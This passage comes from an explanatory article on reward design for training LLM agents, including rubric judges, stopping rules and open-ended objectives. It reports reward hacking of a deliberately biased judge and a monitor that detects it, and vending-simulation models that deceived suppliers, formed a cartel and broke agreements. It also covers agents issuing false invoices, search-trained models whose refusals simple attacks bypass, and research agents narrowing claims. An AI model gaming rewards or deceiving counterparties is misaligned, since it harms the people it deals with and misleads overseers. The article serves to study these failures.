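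They also replace scores with comparisons. A frozen copy of the starting model reads two attempts at a time and picks the better one on each criterion. An attempt's reward is the share of the others it beats, so a story that beats five of seven others earns 0.71. Comparisons give a signal even when every attempt would get the same score, but they can't show whether the group as a whole is good, because the average reward is always one half.

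The next table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to those of the original Qwen3-4B.

| Criteria | Scored one at a time | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Added in stages | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Nearly all of the gain for stories came from the comparisons, while most of the gain for medical advice came from adding criteria in stages. On HealthBench, a fixed rubric raised the score by 8.3%, adding criteria in stages raised it by 13.4%, and combining staged criteria with comparisons raised it by 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that comparisons add less here because medical criteria are easier to judge in isolation.

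Three professional annotators preferred the fully trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which is better evidence than another model's ratings. They didn't compare the fully trained model with one trained on a fixed rubric, so their ratings can't show what the staging added. Motwani and colleagues also tried randomly dropping criteria, which helped on this writing test but hurt on another.

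Comparing every pair of an agent's attempts takes a lot of compute. Eight attempts make 28 pairs for each criterion, and each attempt might be a hundred tool calls long. Motwani and colleagues propose judging a research task in stages, first the sources, then the synthesis and finally the report, but they haven't tested this.

### Planting a bias to test the monitoring

It is hard to tell whether a monitor for reward hacking works when nobody knows if hacking has occurred. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting a known bias in the judge. In their setup, CHERRL, the training reward is

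$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the answer contains the planted feature. The feature was a set of favoured words, a particular format, a blessing or praise for the answer itself. Because the software records both parts separately, the researchers can see when the model starts to collect the bonus at the expense of its work.

Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally learned to exploit features sooner if they already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, took the longest to learn. It also did the most harm on HealthBench, where the model scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias.

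The researchers then gave the training logs, without the clean scores, to an AI agent that could compare early and late answers and run its own calculations. It detected the hacking in all six runs and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. Two monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Looking at steps in isolation makes it hard to notice, for example, that every medical answer now ends with a blessing, which looks harmless in a single answer.

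All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. The planted features are also easier to spot than a judge's habit of crediting half-met criteria. A designer could still test their own monitoring this way, by planting a bias in a short training run and checking whether the monitoring detects it.

### Using a rubric for a long task

All of these experiments scored single answers. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead trained an agent on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which tasks take tens of steps. The training reward came entirely from a judge model, GPT-5.4.

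The judge writes new criteria throughout training. It first reads the task and proposes some, then reads each of the group's six attempts and adds criteria for the subgoals and mistakes it finds there. After merging duplicates, it marks every attempt as passing or failing each criterion, or notes that the criterion doesn't apply. DRACO then discards criteria that no attempt failed. With $p$ passes and $f$ failures, the reward is

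$$R = \frac{p-f}{p+f}$$

so six passes and two failures earn 0.5. A fixed rubric stopped being informative quickly, since the agent was meeting about 95% of it within 25 steps. With rewritten criteria, the agent met 74% on average over the whole run.

The judge also cites the steps behind each verdict, and DRACO uses these citations to divide the attempt's advantage $A$. The quality $Q_j$ of step $j$ is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. The step's weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ if $A$ is positive and $1-Q_j$ if it is negative. Every token in the step then gets

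$$a_j = A\cdot\frac{N w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ is the number in all steps. Suppose an attempt at the Baltic question has an advantage of −0.58 and three steps of equal length. The electricity search has only passes, the population search has one pass and one failure, and the faulty division has only a failure. The weights are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the steps get 0, −0.58 and −1.16. The total is the same as under GRPO, but the good search escapes punishment. It can't earn a reward, however, because no step's advantage can have the opposite sign to the attempt's.

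AppWorld has unit tests that check whether a task succeeded. Gandhi and colleagues used them to evaluate the agents and to train one agent for comparison, but kept them out of DRACO's training. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3.6-27B. The harder tasks include unfamiliar apps, and the banking tasks come from τ-bench, which none of the agents trained on.

| Training reward | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder | Banking |
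|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| True success or failure | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric, credit for steps | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| Rewritten rubric | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| Rewritten rubric, credit for steps (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| DRACO with the agent's starting model as judge | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |

On the normal tasks, DRACO scored 15.9 points higher than the untrained model and 5.3 points higher than training on the true reward. It also cut the average attempt from 18.7 turns to 14.7, although its formula doesn't penalize tool calls. On the harder tasks, it beat training on the true reward by only 1.6 points.

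A judge's scores can train the agent better than the true reward because the true reward here is a single pass or fail. At a success rate of 85%, all six attempts in a group succeed 38% of the time, and GRPO then gets no training signal from the group. The judge can still find criteria that some of the six failed. It is also probably a stronger model than the agent, so its criteria and citations contain knowledge that the unit tests don't. When the agent's own starting model did the judging, the lead on normal tasks shrank from 5.3 points to 1.1.

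Other results also give reason to be cautious about the size of the gains. Random rewards raised the score on normal tasks to 74.0, so about 4.6 points of the 15.9-point gain may have little to do with what the rubric rewards. The plain fixed rubric reached 81.1 on the same tasks and came within a point of DRACO on the harder ones. Each setting had one training run, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

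The experiment is good evidence that a rubric can replace a checker when the task has a definite result. A judge that reads an AppWorld task can largely work out what success requires, and unit tests later showed that the agents had improved. A market report has no such test. Rewriting the criteria might catch faults that a fixed rubric misses, but only if the judge recognises them. The agent's score would rise whether or not the criteria described a good report. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that checking the criteria on such tasks would require human raters. Those raters should compare reports without seeing the rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its preference when the rubric was removed.

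## Judging what carries over to open-ended objectives

Most of the methods described so far come from tasks where a program can check for success. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a market report is finished, whether a research project was worth doing or whether a company is well run. How many of the methods still work on an open-ended objective depends on whether it lacks a known answer or a way to check answers, because an unsolved problem can still have an answer that anyone can check.

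### Unsolved problems with checkable answers

An unproved conjecture can have a perfect verifier. Once someone has written the conjecture in Lean, the program accepts correct proofs and rejects faulty ones, even if no human knows which to expect. AlphaProof learned from this kind of checking. Hubert and colleagues found that its success rate on problems outside the training set rose steadily during reinforcement learning, and that it needed far fewer search steps to reach any given success rate. An open conjecture may be so hard that every attempt fails, but that is an exploration problem, and the designer doesn't have to change what is rewarded.

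The same is true of attempts to set records. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 report by the company Prime Intellect that its agents beat the human baseline. Nobody knew how fast the training could go, but any two attempts could be ranked using a clock and a quality test.

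Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state with a checkable criterion for completion. Proving a conjecture is therefore a task, but "write a useful report on the Baltic electricity market" isn't one until somebody adds a criterion. Researchers can sometimes add one by narrowing the question. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked with an AI model to make a training script run faster. Those using the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment compares models rather than rewards, but it shows that a piece of research can have a machine-readable score. That score does not measure whether a faster script was the thing most worth working on.

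### What each design loses

Suppose the agent's instruction is to write the best report it can on the Baltic electricity market.

A penalty of 1 per step works when the penalties stop only once the agent reaches the goal. Writing a report has no such defined endpoint, so the agent minimizes its total penalty by submitting a blank page immediately. An added penalty for failure would fix this, but someone would then have to decide which reports are failures.

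When a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty per tool call determines how many calls it takes to cancel out that reward. For an open-ended task such as writing a report, the designer has to decide how much better the report must be to justify an extra hour of searching.

Completing every subgoal guarantees success in Lean, where proofs of all the parts prove the whole, but not in open-ended work. A report's sections on demand, prices and power stations can each pass their own check and still contradict one another or miss the reader's question. Something similar may be happening in software companies. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 of them and found that proposed code changes rose by 23% after AI agents arrived. The companies' rate of completing planned tasks and features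 didn't change significantly, and each proposal took 49% longer to get through review.

The loss is easier to overlook with a heuristic. Cheng and colleagues could start from a biased estimate of progress because they gradually shifted back to the true reward. If there is no true reward to return to, the heuristic becomes the objective. If a script counts every new source as progress, the agent can train on it indefinitely without any result contradicting it. Forcing a different first step doesn't work as a check either, because it relies on measuring which route succeeds more often.

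### A stopping rule with a missing number

The problem of pricing an hour becomes clearer in a rule for when to stop. The agent should make another call as long as the expected gain exceeds the price:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{n+1}] - V_n > c$$

$V_n$ is the value of the agent's work after $n$ calls. On the original Baltic question, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, so $V_n$ is the probability that the current answer is right. Suppose the agent has a candidate country with a 50% chance of being right, and successive checks would raise this to 70%, 80%, 85% and 87%. If each check deducts 0.03 from the reward, the first three are worth making because they add 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The fourth would add only 0.02, so the agent should answer after the third. The designer can estimate these probabilities from earlier attempts.

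The rule accounts for only the next call, so it can stop the agent too soon. The electricity table hardly improves the answer until the agent has also found the population table. A better version continues if, for some number $k$ of further calls, the expected gain exceeds $kc$.

For the market report, $V_n$ has to come from another source. A judge might score the report from 0 to 1 and a call might cost \$0.10, but the two can't be compared until someone puts a dollar value on a perfect report. The table shows when the agent should stop for three such values, in two cases that differ in how the score grows with the number of calls, $n$. The score is $1 - 0.9^n$ in the first case and $n/(n+20)$ in the second, where the gains from each extra call shrink more slowly.

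| Value of a perfect report | Calls if gains shrink quickly | Calls if gains shrink slowly |
|---|---|---|
| \$10 | 22 | 25 |
| \$100 | 44 | 121 |
| \$1,000 | 66 | 427 |

If the gains from further calls shrink quickly, a tenfold error in the value changes the answer by only 22 calls, which a designer could accept. If they shrink slowly, the number of calls depends almost entirely on the guessed value. A company that orders the report might not know whether it is worth \$100 or \$1,000 until long after acting on it.

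The calculation also assumes that a report's value is proportional to its score. An improvement from 0.8 to 0.9 could make no difference to the reader, or it could correct an error that would have led to a bad investment. A judge's score can also keep rising while the work gets worse, as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, so the agent might keep making tool calls that harm the report.

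### Average reward for work that never ends

An agent that runs a shop has no last step. Any profitable shop earns an infinite total if it runs forever, so the undiscounted return can't rank one profitable policy above another. Discounting makes the totals finite, but the ranking then depends on the discount factor. Suppose one policy earns \$20 a day from the start, while another earns nothing for 100 days and \$25 a day afterwards. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the first is worth \$2,000 and the second about \$915. With a factor of 0.999, the first is worth \$20,000 and the second about \$22,600.

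The standard alternative is to maximise the average reward per step over the long run:

$$\rho(\pi) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

The second policy is better by this measure because it averages \$25 a day in the long run. Learning methods for average reward typically subtract an estimate of $\rho$ from every reward, so a step that earns less than the average counts as a loss. This subtraction acts as a time penalty that the designer doesn't have to set.

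This solves part of the stopping problem. Suppose the agent writes one report after another, each needing five calls of preparation and then $n$ calls that bring its score to $1 - 0.9^n$. The average score earned per call is

$$\frac{1 - 0.9^n}{n + 5}$$

which is highest at $n = 8$, where it is 0.0438. The eighth call adds 0.048 to the report, which is more than the average, and a ninth would add 0.043, which is less. The agent should therefore stop after eight and start the next report. The dollar value of a perfect report has dropped out of the calculation, because an extra call on this report costs a call on the next one.

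That works only if another report of similar value is always waiting. Average reward can put a value on the agent's time, but the score still has to measure how good a report is. Average reward also isn't affected by anything that happens for a limited time. A shop that cheats its customers for a year and then reforms has the same long-run average as one that was honest throughout, if both end up earning the same per day. Plain GRPO needs finite attempts to compare, so in practice the designer would have to divide the endless task into periods, such as a year, and choose a date on which the score counts.

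### Goals that no reward for single steps can express

Even a designer who knows exactly what the agent should do may be unable to express it as a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove this for three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. Markov rewards can express many of these tasks, but each type includes some that they can't.

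A small example shows why. Suppose a report has two sections that quote prices. Euros are fine and dollars are fine, as long as both sections use the same currency. Let $a_E$ and $a_D$ be the rewards for choosing euros or dollars in the first section, and $b_E$ and $b_D$ the rewards in the second, where the state doesn't record the earlier choice. Both consistent reports have to earn more than both mixed ones, which would require

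$$(a_E + b_E) + (a_D + b_D) > (a_E + b_D) + (a_D + b_E)$$

But the two sides contain the same four numbers, so they are always equal, and no choice of rewards will do.

The difficulty disappears if the state includes the earlier choice, as a language model's history does. A judge that reads the finished report can also reward consistency. For LLM agents, the theorem is therefore mainly a reason to be careful with bonuses for single steps.

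Training on a score for each whole attempt maximises the average score, so it doesn't reward variety across attempts. A laboratory that starts ten research projects may want the agents to try different ideas. If one idea scores 0.6 on average and another 0.5, scoring each project separately will always favour ten copies of the first. To reward variety, the designer has to score the ten projects together.

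Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But it requires the designer's specification of acceptable behaviour, which nobody has for a market report.

### Research questions without a checker

To test a reward design, researchers have to train the same model with different rewards and compare the results. In studies of open-ended work, researchers usually evaluate a model that has already been trained, so they test the model together with its harness and instructions.

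Kirgis and colleagues ran such a test with the research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but weren't yet public. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have drifted from what it was built for. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 for calls to the model, further credit for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

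The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Their early ideas also resembled the original authors' ideas. These attempts would have scored highly under a reward for such milestones.

The agents mostly went wrong in judging what to do next. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When small tests gave disappointing results, the agents narrowed their claims instead of designing stronger tests or starting again. An AI reviewer built into the setup rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

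Both agents finished with more than half of their \$3,000 unspent, but Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same flaws. If an agent doesn't know what to change, the expected gain from another call may be close to zero, so stopping early may have been consistent with the stopping rule, even if a skilled researcher could have used the money well. When the researchers repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and its paper had many of the same faults.

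The reviewer rejected the papers consistently, so it might be usable as a training reward. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research could drive rapid progress. But both papers were bad, so the team couldn't tell whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones or rejects everything.

Two questions are also a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have led one of them to argue that what it couldn't build was impossible. Still, the reviewers' objections are specific, and the AI reviewer had raised many of them too.

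Results from inside AI companies, where people supply the judgement, are more favourable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually close access to one of these companies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely through human researchers who use models as assistants. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. If the estimate is right, agents can contribute a lot to open-ended research without being able to carry it out alone. Neither study varied a reward, so they don't show whether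 a better one would have improved the agents' judgement.

### Passing tests and being fit to merge

A program that passes its tests isn't necessarily one that a project would accept. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for problems from SWE-bench Verified. The main analysis counted only patches that passed the benchmark's tests as candidates for acceptance. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, without knowing which patches were by humans. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency.

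Even after this correction, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests weren't fit to merge. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, the estimated 50% time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

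A designer who trained agents like these on the tests alone would therefore give full reward to a lot of work that a maintainer would send back. But many of the faults are easy to name. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier comparison, checked for missing tests, missing documentation, formatting errors and code that is hard to maintain, all of which could go into a rubric. METR also points out that the agents had one try and no feedback, unlike human developers, and that better prompts might fix many of the problems. OpenAI notes that tests can also be too strict, since those written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions, although METR found this in only one of 27 problems it checked.

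The comparison is old by the standards of the field, and METR's list of research notes shows no repeat of it up to the end of November 2026. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), instead reports rapid gains on tasks relevant to AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. The nearest thing to a newer result comes from a software vendor's blog. Hyrax (2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers turned their own standards into explicit criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 met these criteria on 51.8% of the 150 tasks in the benchmark's broadest set. The maintainers reportedly spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in total. Expert judgement can therefore be turned into a checkable reward, but few designers of training tasks could get that much expert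 time.

### Money as the score

A bank balance seems to be a workable score for an open-ended objective, because a program can read it and it sums up a year of decisions in one number. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model \$500 and a simulated vending-machine business to run for one year, then scores it on the money it has at the end. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of \$15,515, so the best models can keep a simple business going over a long period.

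The balance doesn't record how the agent earned the money. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported on six runs each of three new models, all of which deceived their suppliers:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | \$14,428 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | \$10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments as a written policy |
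| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$9,235 | Made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

Earlier models behaved worse when they competed against one another. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in February, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel and sent rivals to expensive suppliers. In a later contest described in Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The three models tested in September didn't collude.

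None of this proves that the score caused the misconduct. The models were told to make as much money as they could, and Andon Labs didn't run a version that deducted money for deception. It is also unclear whether deception was profitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and still earned less than its predecessor. Training on such a score is risky because if a lie saves \$200 and nothing else changes the balance, the agent gets a higher reward for lying. The end date makes this worse, because a supplier who discovers on day 366 that the agent cheated can't affect the result.

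Real businesses have so far given a much weaker signal. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave seven models \$300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Together they earned nothing. One sent strangers invoices for more than \$12,000 for work it hadn't done, and the company voided them. Another sent unwanted emails to job seekers. Most of the agents chose to sleep most of the time, in one case for over 40 hours without a break.

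If a designer had trained on these seven attempts as a group, revenue would have been a useless reward, because every attempt scored zero. Subtracting costs would have separated them, but it would have favoured whichever agent spent the least, so sleeping, a form of tool avoidance, would probably have ranked near the top. If a stranger had paid one of the false invoices, the fraud would have earned the highest reward in the group. This is one company's account of one run per model, but Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which scores models on the real profits of businesses they invent, shows a similar lack of success. The businesses on its page had made between zero and four sales each, and all had lost money.

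### Side effects and successful transfer

Training can also change behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search is Unsafe*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) examined models trained with reinforcement learning to search. The models still refused most harmful requests, as they had learned to do in earlier instruction training, but simple attacks could get around the refusals. The researchers attribute this to the fact that effective searches were rewarded whether or not they were harmful. A developer who looked only at answer accuracy would have missed the change, but measuring refusals before and after training, including under attack, would reveal it.

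Encouragingly, agents trained with TRACE on synthetic questions did better on real web-search benchmarks, and two of CARE-PO's three model sizes kept their accuracy on unfamiliar questions with fewer calls. In both cases, the researchers trained the same model with different rewards, so the results are evidence about the rewards. But the new tasks, like the training tasks, had answers that a program could check.

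Less evidence exists for more open-ended tasks. Kirgis's team had earlier tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that developed and published an iPhone app on its own. Building an app has no single right answer, but the result reflects the model and its harness together and doesn't show which training reward helped. Motwani and colleagues come closest to testing a reward on open-ended work. Professional annotators preferred their trained model's stories to the original model's. But a person can read a story in a few minutes, while human experts would need days per attempt to check whether the same kind of reward improves a week of research.
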